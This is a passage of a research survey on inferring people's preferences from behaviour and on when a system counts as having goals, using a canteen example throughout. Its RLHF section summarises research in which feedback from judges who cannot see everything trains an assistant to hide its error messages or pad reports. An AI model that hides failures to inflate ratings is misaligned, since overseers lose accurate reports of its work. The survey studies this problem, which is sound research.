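
Planning with a neural network reduced performance. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning procedure recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the two successful learning methods, which used the network, recovered between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the demonstrator's biases helped, but that the network's crude planning outweighed the benefit.

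Later work avoided much of that drawback by dropping the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. On the same kind of mazes, it came close to the maximum for every demonstrator.

They also tested it with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it in the right place. The program trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. In one test the demonstrator only reached towards the target and never touched the object. An arm trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Arms trained by three imitation methods ended no closer than they started.

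In a simpler reaching task, the program worked well even when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as their error followed a rule that the program could reverse. Unlabelled behaviour cannot show whether a demonstrator moves towards good outcomes or away from them, but a few labelled rewards can.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and under some technical conditions, the inferred rewards approach the probability-weighted average of all the reward functions that could have produced the behaviour. The new behaviour must come from the same source as the training examples. With too few labelled situations, the program sometimes inferred rewards that the arm could collect without doing the task.

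The researchers knew the correct rewards in these experiments because they had written them. Chan and colleagues explain why this is hard to do for people. An experimenter could collect volunteers' behaviour and ask them for their reward functions, but would have to trust their reports or infer the rewards in some other way. If those reports or inferences were wrong, a program that reproduced them perfectly would still pass every test.

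In the canteen example, someone would have to label other customers as tempted or as keen to impress, and those labels would determine how the program interpreted this customer. Researchers can avoid the problem in a laboratory by assigning people a goal, such as landing a simulated spacecraft on a marked pad. But people may show different biases there than they do at lunch. Shah and colleagues call their own assumption of a constant planner strong because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

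### Counting only the choices that agree

Economists who judge whether a policy has left people better off must also deal with conflicting choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that needs no model of the mind. They describe every choice by the available options and its ancillary conditions, such as timing or wording, which may affect what people do but which the economist considers irrelevant to their welfare. One option counts as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the conditions.

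Suppose the canteen also serves soup, and the customer never chooses it when there is salad, whether choosing a day ahead or at the counter. The rule then ranks salad above soup. It does not rank salad against cake, because the customer sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. The rule avoids unfounded conclusions by leaving options unranked when people's choices conflict, but those are the cases where an adviser most needs help.

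Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to narrow these gaps by discarding choices that other evidence shows to be unreliable. This works well when someone misperceives the options, as when Sam ate wasabi, believing it was avocado cream. But the canteen customer knows what both dishes are. To discard the choices made at the counter, an economist would have to count temptation as a malfunction, which brings back the assumption the rule was meant to avoid.

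In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise economists who try to find people's true preferences by removing mistakes from their choices. They argue that these economists picture a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and assume that the agent's consistent preferences would appear if the shell stopped distorting its decisions. They find no psychological basis for assuming that there is such an agent.

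Their argument holds even if people reason well. The customer could have perfect attention, memory and self-control and still find cake more appealing when it is in front of them than they did the day before. Neither feeling is an error of logic, because the rules of good reasoning don't determine how much one should want cake. Removing every mistake could therefore leave the customer's preferences as dependent on the situation as before.

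This is a serious objection to any attempt to complete the ranking of salad and cake. It is a much weaker objection to Bernheim and Rangel's original rule, which ranks salad above soup without assuming that the customer has a settled view about cake.

### Partial preferences and people's views of their own preferences

Armstrong's *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019) proposes normative assumptions that draw on what people think as well as what they do, and describes how one might combine a person's preferences into a utility function. It starts from partial preferences, which are a person's mental comparisons of imagined situations that differ in a few respects. For example, the customer might picture the afternoon after a salad and the afternoon after cake, and feel that the first is better. The central assumption is that such feelings are part of the person's values.

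These pieces are numerous and often contradictory, and they cover only the situations a person has thought about. The agenda therefore also uses meta-preferences, people's preferences about their own preferences. If the customer wishes they cared less about cake, the procedure gives the craving less weight. Where meta-preferences give no guidance, the procedure uses default rules chosen by its designers. Armstrong aims for a utility function that is good enough and avoids disasters, and does not expect a uniquely correct one.

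He has also considered using expressed regret to identify mistakes. If the customer says in the afternoon that the cake was a bad idea, an observer could add the assumption that regrets are sincere and conclude that choosing it was a lapse.

In the canteen example, these assumptions would probably favour the temptation reading. But people may express regret, or a wish to care less about cake, just for show, as they may have done with the advance order. Giving weight to people's views about their own preferences also favours what they say on reflection over what they enjoy at lunch. That may be the right choice, but it assumes much of what the procedure was supposed to find out.

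The default rules raise a similar difficulty, because two teams of designers could agree about all of a person's partial preferences and still combine them into different utility functions, and the person's behaviour would not show which function was better. The agenda also depends on finding the comparisons people make in thought, either by asking them, though the wording of a question can influence the answer, or by reading the comparisons from the brain.

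### Which errors in the assumptions do no harm

Any usable model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour will be wrong somewhere. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors are harmless when data are unlimited. Suppose an observer assumes that a person turns rewards into behaviour by rule f, but the person actually follows rule g. If the person's true reward function is R, the observer sees the behaviour g(R) and infers some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). f is robust to the error if R′ is always equivalent to R for the observer's purposes.

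They prove that this happens exactly when g equals f applied to an equivalent reward function. So the person may depart from the assumed rule only if they still behave like someone who follows it and has equivalent values.

Suppose the customer values salad more than cake, by the same amount on both occasions. Call two reward functions equivalent if they make the same dish best on each occasion. If the customer had picked salad 60% of the time at the counter, an observer who assumed noisy rationality would estimate salad's reward there to be 0.41 higher than cake's. That estimate would be too low, but the observer would still serve the right dish. At the actual rate of 30%, the observer would infer that the customer prefers cake and serve the wrong dish.

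The general result has the same form. As Schwarzer and colleagues summarise it, assuming noisy rationality leads to the best policies only if people take the best actions most often. A bias can therefore make people less reliable without doing harm, as long as they still take the better action more often than the worse one.

Skalse and Abate also consider a stricter standard, under which equivalent reward functions must rank all policies in the same order. The inference fails this standard even for the customer who picks salad 60% of the time at the counter. The observer would infer a gap of 1.39 for the day-ahead lunch and 0.41 for the counter lunch. If the canteen could guarantee salad at only one of the two lunches, the observer would choose the day-ahead one, although the choice makes no difference by the customer's own values.

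### What a wrong model costs, and what a right one gains

Chan and colleagues measured the harm to inference by simulating people with each of the biases in their list, which let them choose both the bias and the true rewards. They generated 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, and calculated how much probability an ideal observer would give to the true function after watching a stretch of behaviour.

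When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality, the inferences could be worse than the observer's initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person in a small grid world heads for a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. An observer who assumes the person considered both rewards concludes that the distant one cannot be much larger.

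Much of this loss disappeared when the observer knew roughly how the person was biased. Assuming the right kind of bias was often enough, even with the wrong strength. An observer who modelled short-sightedness as steep discounting when the person planned only a few steps ahead, or the reverse, also did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

More surprisingly, they found that biased people's preferences can be easier to infer than rational people's. With the longest stretches of behaviour, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which an observer who modelled it correctly learned more than from a perfectly rational person. In a simulated driving task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four reward functions tested, so an observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when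 speed mattered enough and otherwise merged into the lane, which gave the observer half of the information needed to identify the reward function.

A mistake is informative when its form depends on what the person wants, just as a noisy judge's errors show how strongly the judge prefers one option to another. But an observer needs a precise model of the bias to learn from such mistakes, and Chan and colleagues did not test real people.

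An observer's model may include the right kind of bias and still contain small errors. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first show that such errors can badly distort the inferred rewards when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of observations, a person could differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, and the observer's estimate of their rewards could still have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

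The proof uses a hypothetical person who is unusually likely to take exactly the actions in the data, for reasons unrelated to their rewards. This person departs from the model's predictions only in very narrow ranges of action, so the person and the model remain close overall, but all the evidence comes from those ranges. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

Their second result excludes it by requiring behaviour to respond smoothly to rewards, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. The average squared error in the inferred rewards is then at most 2/c times the average distance between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, where c measures how strongly the condition holds, so improving the model lowers the limit on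 the error.

The researchers tested this with simulated biases in grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, and with ten people who played the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards a copy of what the players did.

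This is encouraging for tasks in which the goal is a single unknown number and everyone agrees what it is. It does not help the canteen manager, because Hong and colleagues measure distance by comparing the person's behaviour with what the model predicts for someone with the person's true rewards. Suppose temptation is the right explanation and the manager assumes self-image. With the true gap of 1.39, the self-image model predicts salad 97% of the time a day ahead and 80% at the counter, while the actual figures are 80% and 30%. The manager cannot discover this large error without already knowing the true gap, because the model fits the behaviour perfectly with the gap the manager infers, −0.85.

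Hong and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the data identify a single reward function. They show that a better model of mistakes leads to better inferences, but not how an observer could tell from behaviour which model is better.

### Judges who do not see everything

False beliefs among human judges have become a practical concern in training language models. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pieces of a model's behaviour, a program infers a reward function from their judgements, and developers then train the model to earn more of that reward. The usual method assumes that the judges are noisily rational and know what happened, but a model may run commands or read web pages that they never see.

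*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that if judges are noisily rational about what they believe happened, the inferred rewards measure how good the behaviour looks to them. Suppose an assistant tries to install some software and fails. A judge who saw the error message would rate this −5. If the assistant hides the message, the judge sees an empty log and thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0, and a 10% chance of a hidden failure. The rating rises to −0.5, so training rewards the assistant for hiding its errors.

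Judges can also be too suspicious. If they take a silent log to mean that the assistant skipped the work, the assistant learns to print long reports that the judges would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this problem overjustification and the earlier one deceptive inflation. They prove that a policy trained on such feedback shows at least one of these problems, compared with the truly optimal policy, if what judges see is fully determined by what happened, the trained policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best to the judges.

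A program that knew the judges' beliefs could correct for them. In four simulated cases based on these two examples, the usual method always learned a wrong policy, while a program that took the beliefs into account learned the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback was not enough to determine the answer.

In the example with long reports, the judgements and beliefs together determine how much the judge values each course of events, up to an added constant, so small errors about the beliefs cause only small errors in the values. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. The judges therefore give both cases the same rating, and their feedback reveals only the average value of the two. A reward function can fit every judgement while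 assigning an enormous positive value to succeeding with the messages off and an equally extreme negative value to succeeding with them on. An assistant trained on that function would still learn to hide its errors, even though the program modelled the judges correctly.

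## When does a system have goals or beliefs to be found?

Every method of correcting for mistakes assumes that the system has goals and beliefs, which may be false. On one reading of the canteen table, the customer responds to the order form and the counter but has no preference about lunch. Responding to its surroundings is not enough to show that a system has goals or beliefs, since a falling stone does that too.

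Several philosophers have approached the question by describing how an observer would attribute goals and beliefs to a stranger. On their accounts, a system's goals and beliefs are whatever the best attribution says they are. Researchers in AI and cognitive science have since formalized versions of this idea.

### Radical interpretation

Donald Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) considers an observer who has to understand speakers without knowing their language or their opinions. Suppose the observer notices that Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it when it is dry. The sentence could mean that it is raining, or it could mean that it is dry and Kurt is always wrong about the weather. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the observer assumes that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent by the observer's own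 standards. He argued that this assumption is necessary, because if no interpretation makes a creature's beliefs largely true and consistent, we have no reason to think it has beliefs at all.

David Lewis gave the problem a more general form in a 1974 article with the same title. His observer knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, and has to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis listed six constraints on the answer:

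- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he should, given the evidence and training he has had.
- Rationalisation: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: his words have meanings under which he is generally truthful.
- Generativity: those meanings follow reasonably simple and uniform rules.
- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
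- Triangle: his beliefs come out the same whether we describe them in his language or in ours.

Only charity and rationalisation apply to a system without a language. They rule out the most absurd accounts of the canteen customer, such as that the customer wants to avoid both salad and cake. But they can't settle whether the customer gave in to temptation or gave a flattering self-report, because sensible people do both.

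Davidson accepted that several interpretations might fit a speaker equally well. He compared them to temperature scales, which use different numbers for the same facts. The comparison is less convincing in the customer's case, because the competing interpretations lead to different conclusions about which lunch to offer.

Lewis accepted that imperfect answers could tie when no answer satisfies all the constraints, but he refused to accept that two different answers could both be perfect. If someone proved that his constraints permitted this, he wrote, it would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He presented this as a statement of faith, and the canteen manager cannot learn from it what the missing constraint might be. It could concern Karl's brain, since Lewis's observer knows about more than Karl's behaviour.

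### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, then predict that it will act on them. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and distinguished it from predicting a system's behaviour from physics or from what it was designed to do.

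*Real Patterns* (1991) explains in what sense such beliefs exist. Data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description has to include a list of exceptions. For instance, "black and white bars, with these stray dots" can be much shorter than a list of all the dots in a picture. Attributing a desire to catch a train can likewise summarise thousands of bodily movements.

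The canteen customer's choices contain a pattern in this sense. A plain record of 200 lunches, half ordered ahead and half chosen at the counter, takes 200 bits. A code based on the customer's usual rates of 80% and 30% takes about 160 bits on average. But explanations based on temptation, a flattering self-report or changing tastes all imply the same two rates, so each saves the same 40 bits.

Dennett accepted this kind of indeterminacy. Two observers might attribute different beliefs to one person, dismiss different parts of the person's behaviour as noise, and both predict well. He thought no deeper fact would make one of them right. He also expected such cases to be rare, and illustrated this in *Intuition Pumps* (2013) with a small crossword that has two complete solutions. Such puzzles become much harder to construct as the grid grows.

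The crossword comparison is persuasive for a person's beliefs as a whole, since each attribution has to fit with many others. It is less persuasive when competing attributions fit the behaviour equally well and observing more behaviour would not decide between them. In the picnic example, no number of bets could show whether a person thought rain was 50% or 80% likely.

### Which systems have an interpretation

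*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of part of Dennett's idea. It describes a system only by its policy. To interpret the system, an observer imagines a world that receives the system's actions and supplies its sensory inputs. The world also produces a success signal, which the system never receives. The paper calls the world and its success signal together a teleo-environment.

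A teleo-environment represents both a system's beliefs and its goal. The imagined world represents what the system believes, so it need not resemble the real one, and the goal is for success to occur at least once. An observer may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if no other policy would be more likely than the system's own to succeed in that world.

Every system has at least one such interpretation, because in a world where success is impossible, all policies do equally well and so all are optimal. McGregor and colleagues therefore also consider the stricter condition that the system's policy is the only optimal one. The teleo-environment then specifies the policy, so anyone who knows the system's goal and beliefs can work out exactly what it will do. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that a teleo-environment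 can specify a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic.

A random policy cannot be the only optimal one. Suppose the customer orders salad with a probability of 80% and cake otherwise. The overall chance of success is a weighted average of the chances after ordering each dish. At least one of those chances is no lower than the average, so always ordering that dish would do at least as well.

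For a deterministic policy, the observer can imagine a world that checks each action against what the policy would do. Success has a probability of 3/4 at each step but becomes impossible after the first mismatch. Only the original policy is certain to succeed eventually, because its actions always match. A system whose first mismatch is its third action, for example, has a (1/4)³ = 1/64 chance of never succeeding.

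This interpretation is like defining a reward for doing whatever the policy does. Under it, the system believes that it must act exactly as it does or lose any chance of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a belief would rarely if ever help explain a real agent, but their framework provides no way to rank permissible interpretations. They consider this a crucial gap because Dennett held that the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others.

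They suspect that the solution involves limits on what a system can remember or compute. Such limits do change the theorem. For example, suppose a driver must pass one exit and take the next, but cannot tell the exits apart or remember having passed one. The driver will fail by always turning off or by never turning off. Turning off at random, with a probability of one half at each exit, succeeds on 25% of trips, and any other probability does worse. A random policy can therefore be the only optimal one for a driver without memory.

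The framework also shows how a goal can distort the beliefs an observer infers. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding immediately and entering room X. Otherwise, it enters room Y, which looks the same. Action A produces another success if the system is in X, and action B produces a first success if it is in Y. A system that only needs to succeed once should always choose B, because in X it has already succeeded.

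Two interpretations fit this choice equally well. The system may be certain it is in Y, although the odds are nine to one against, or it may think it is probably in X but that nothing it does there matters. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can describe a system's beliefs in either of these ways whenever the system is optimal for some teleo-environment.

### Internal states as beliefs

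Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require an interpretation to give meaning to a system's internal states as well as its actions. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot directly see the world's state.) Each internal state represents a set of probabilities for the hidden state of an imagined world. When the system receives an input, its new internal state must represent the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. Its output must be the best action given those probabilities and some reward function.

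One example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. The machine outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, and after each input it calculates a new number with a fixed formula. If the number is 0.5, the machine outputs 2. If the next input is 1, the new number is 0.648.

Biehl and Virgo interpret the number as the probability that a hidden state, which one can picture as a switch, is in position 1. In their imagined world, output 2 lowers this probability from 50% to 45%. An input of 1 then has a probability of 90% if the switch is in position 1 and 40% if it is in position 2. Bayes' rule gives

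(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648,

which is the number the machine calculated.

The switch does not have to exist, because Biehl and Virgo require the machine's beliefs to be consistent but not correct. Even a machine without outputs can have consistent beliefs about a world that it influences, though its "actions" then exist only in the interpretation.

Their condition is harder to satisfy than optimality in a teleo-environment, since the internal states have to change in the right way. It may be too strict, because it requires exact Bayesian updating and so excludes systems that only approximate Bayes' rule. It also assumes that the observer knows how the machine works inside, which the observer cannot learn from a policy. McGregor and colleagues note that if a system's states have a consistent interpretation as beliefs, there is more than one such interpretation.

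### Agents and devices

A consistent interpretation may still describe a system poorly. If we say that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground, we then have to explain why it follows a parabola. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to decide when goals are worth attributing to a system.

They compare two kinds of description. A device is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for achieving it. The observer lists possible devices and possible goals, and initially gives each list a probability of one half. After observing some behaviour, the observer calculates

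P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agents) / [P(behaviour | agents) + P(behaviour | devices)].

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid that contained four balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it. An agent headed for one of the balloons, perhaps with some errors. The likelihoods they report imply these odds:

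| What the triangle did | Odds |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Hundreds of millions to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to a balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The inefficient route is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one because the balloon was hard to reach, and a simple device would be unlikely to get there.

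In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then went to a different one. The odds were about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent when the agents on the list could change goals, but about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device when they could not. The same behaviour led to opposite verdicts, depending on whether the observer had allowed for changes of goal.

A longer list does not remove this dependence. Suppose the observer includes every device that a computer could simulate and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs take a goal and calculate the best actions for it, so any agent can also be described as a device, though the description is somewhat longer. The odds can therefore never favour agents over devices by more than a fixed factor, however much the observer sees. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity relies on a similar constant.

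Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices that take a long time to run. But this can make everything look like an agent, so they propose a compensating penalty on goals. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau's team tested the method only in small grid worlds.

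The theorem about deterministic policies poses a more basic challenge. If every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some goal and some beliefs, then optimal behaviour has no special features that identify an agent. Orseau and colleagues avoid this result in their experiment by considering only four goals and assuming the system knows the grid.

### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

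*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that what a system actually does is not enough to show that it has a goal. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm, for example, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

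In the main example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, and it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right. Going right therefore finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and going left with probability 30%. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips, going left becomes the better choice. A mouse that changes direction after learning about the change, for example through repeated trials, passes the test.

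A thermostat alone does not count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test, because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who had known about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The finished policy no longer adapts, but the training process would produce a different policy in a different environment.

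This test excludes some trivial goals, such as performing certain actions for their own sake, because a system with only that goal would have no reason to change its actions when their effects changed. But if the adaptation happens during design or training, the system's policy is not enough evidence to apply the test. For example, we cannot tell from a finished thermostat's responses what its designers would have done with a different heater.

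If a system can learn about the change while operating, its complete policy includes how it would adapt. An observer can then apply the test to that policy, but a reward for following the policy, including its adaptations, will still fit the system's behavior. Passing the test therefore shows that a system responds to the effects of its actions, but not which goal explains the response.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

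MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how goal-directed a system is instead of sorting systems into agents and non-agents. Given a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function, they predict what a noisily rational system with that goal would do. They choose the noise level that gives the best predictions and compare these with predictions that treat every choice as random. The score is the average difference between the log probabilities that the two sets of predictions assign to the system's actual choices, summed over all decisions.

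Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of its choices has an average log probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Assuming random choice gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

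MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utilities does not change the score, and that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot influence. The score does not distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be accidental. The researchers mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

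A high score shows that a goal predicts behaviour well, but the best predictor may not be what the person wants. Suppose the canteen customer orders ahead and chooses at the counter equally often. The goal of eating salad scores 0.005 per lunch, because its best single prediction is a 55% chance of salad at every lunch. The goal of eating salad when ordering ahead and cake at the counter scores 0.13. But if the customer chooses cake because of temptation, they want salad in both situations.

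When the observer has no particular goal in mind, the measure uses the best score from a set of candidate goals. The result depends heavily on which goals are in the set. If one of them rewards doing exactly what the system does, every deterministic system gets the maximum score.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations instead. The customer's scores don't justify such a strong conclusion about measurement, because two observers who agree on the candidate goals will calculate the same score. However, they may have no objective reason to agree on those goals.

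### A thermostat and a maze-solver

A thermostat illustrates how these tests differ. It has two inputs, too cold and too warm, and two outputs, heating on and heating off, so there are four possible devices, one for each way of matching outputs to inputs. Suppose the observer considers four goals: making the room as hot as possible, as cold as possible, close to the target temperature, or far from it. Each goal leads to the behaviour of exactly one device. If the four devices are equally likely, and so are the four goals, the thermostat's behaviour has a probability of 1/4 under either list, and the odds between agent and device are even.

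Now suppose a maze has 20 junctions, each with a left and a right turn, and 20 chambers, each with a different set of correct turns. An observer puts a system at every junction once, and it always takes the correct turn for the same chamber. A device is a table with one turn per junction, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible devices. If each device is equally likely, the observed turns have a probability of about one in a million. If the system is instead an agent equally likely to have any of the 20 chambers as its goal, their probability is 1/20. The odds are therefore about 52,000 to 1 in favor of an agent.

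| Test | Thermostat | Maze-solver |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of agent against device | Even | 52,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Adapts if its actions have other effects | No, unless its design process counts | Only if it works out a new route |
| Goal-directedness over 20 choices | 13.9 | 13.9 |

The maze-solver might have memorised its 20 turns. If so, it would keep making them after someone rebuilt the maze, and would fail Kenton and colleagues' test despite the odds of 52,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar case, the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. This part can play well without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its numerical settings.

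If each system makes 20 choices and always chooses correctly, both get the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which is 20 × 0.69 = 13.9. The thermostat scores this high even though a two-line table describes it completely, because the measure compares a goal with random choice rather than with a simple rule.

### The dispute about coherence

Some researchers have argued that sufficiently capable AI systems will have goals, so nobody needs to test whether they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the reasoning in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). If a system's choices do not fit any utility function, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Capable systems will avoid such losses, so they will behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

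Suppose a canteen customer with a salad pays 10 cents to exchange it for cake, then 10 cents to exchange the cake for soup, and then 10 cents to exchange the soup for salad. The customer ends up with the original dish and 30 cents less. If the customer prefers more money to less, no utility function that depends only on the final dish and the remaining money can explain these trades.

Rohin Shah replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that a utility function can also depend on the whole history of events. Such a function can assign 1 to every history in which the system acts as it actually does, and 0 to all others. By this standard, the customer who makes all three exchanges is maximising utility, and so is a robot that only twitches. If goals can depend on whole histories, any behaviour is consistent with having a goal, so the coherence argument does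 not show that a capable system will try to achieve anything in the world.

Richard Ngo reached a similar conclusion in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Preferences that concern only the state of the world at one moment leave out things people care about, such as how that state arose, but if preferences can concern entire sequences of states, every sequence of actions is coherent.

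One response is to restrict what goals can be about. If the canteen customer's goals can concern only the final dish and the remaining money, stopping after zero, one or two exchanges is still consistent with some permitted goal. Only making all three exchanges is ruled out, and only if we ignore any pleasure the customer takes in exchanging dishes. As with Sen's guest and the last apple, someone has to decide which features of a situation may matter to the chooser.

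Katja Grace defended a weaker version of the argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She accepted that a system can be coherent without having interesting goals. But she argued that a system that cares about outcomes has a reason to change its choices when it notices that they work against each other, so its behaviour may become more goal-directed over time. This argument applies only to systems that already care about outcomes to some degree.

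In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley objected to an earlier step, arguing that a system can avoid such losses without maximising expected utility. Suppose a customer prefers a large salad to a small one but has no preference between either salad and cake. This is not indifference, because making the salad slightly better would not settle the choice. The customer might exchange the large salad for cake and then the cake for the small salad, ending up worse off. They can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one they turned down earlier, even though no single utility function represents their preferences.

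## Does looking inside the system settle the matter?

A program that has memorised the turns of a maze can behave exactly like one that works them out, as long as the maze stays the same, but someone who reads the two programs can tell them apart. Philosophers have used more extreme cases, in which two systems would respond alike to every possible stimulus, to argue that behaviour does not determine what goes on in a mind. If they are right, a complete description of a system's responses may leave out facts about what it values, and an observer would have to look for those facts in its program or brain.

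### Pain without pain behaviour

In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) attacks logical behaviourism, which originally held that one can translate all talk about minds into talk about actual or potential behaviour. He compares pain to polio. After doctors discovered that a virus causes polio, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease, because "polio" had always referred to whatever normally produces those symptoms. Putnam thinks that pain, similarly, is what normally makes people wince and scream, so it could exist without either.

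Putnam imagines a community of super-spartans, whose adults suppress every sign of pain for ideological reasons. They dislike pain as much as anyone and will admit to being in pain, but only in a pleasant, even voice. A behaviourist might reply that we can still ascribe pain to them because their children cry. Putnam then supposes that, after millions of years, their children are born already talking and sharing the adults' beliefs. If one adult gave up the ideology and began to scream, the behaviourist would have to say that this one adult had made it proper to ascribe pain to the whole species. Putnam finds that absurd.

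*Some objections to behaviorism* quotes a further case from Putnam, in which the people of "X-world" don't even admit to pain and pretend not to know what it is. Putnam concludes that if this story contains no hidden contradiction, people can be in pain without any of the usual behaviour, and logical behaviourism is a mistake.

A complete policy gives the behaviourist a better reply, because it includes what an X-worlder would do after any argument, drug or change of company. If some such history would end the pretence, the pain does affect the policy. Putnam would have to add that nothing could ever end the pretence, and it is then harder to be sure that the X-worlders are still pretending.

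A fault in the brain could hide a desire more thoroughly than willpower could. Suppose someone wants two things, but a fault has disconnected one want from everything they say and do. No response to any stimulus would reveal that want. An observer might find it by examining the brain, but would still have to decide whether it was a wish worth serving or a leftover mechanism.

### Conversation without thought

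In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that perfect actors do not refute behaviourism about intelligence. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all. Someone who feels no pain can pretend to be in pain, but a system that could pretend to be intelligent in every conversation would apparently have to be intelligent. The behaviourist can therefore define intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers to whatever anyone might say.

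Block's counterexample is a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's contributions are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When a person types a line, the machine finds a conversation on the list that starts with that line and sends the next line of that conversation. After the person replies, it finds a conversation that starts with all three lines, and so on. The machine can talk sensibly about anything, but it only looks up its replies. Block concludes that it has no intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system processes information. He allows that Martians who reasoned by quite different methods could be as intelligent as we are.

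Block's machine looks up its responses in a policy table. If a person and a machine share a policy, any extraction rule that uses only the policy must ascribe the same values to both, so if only the person has values, the rule is wrong about one of them. A simpler device, with two stored percentages and a random number generator, could reproduce both rows of the canteen customer's lunch table, but nobody would say it had given in to temptation.

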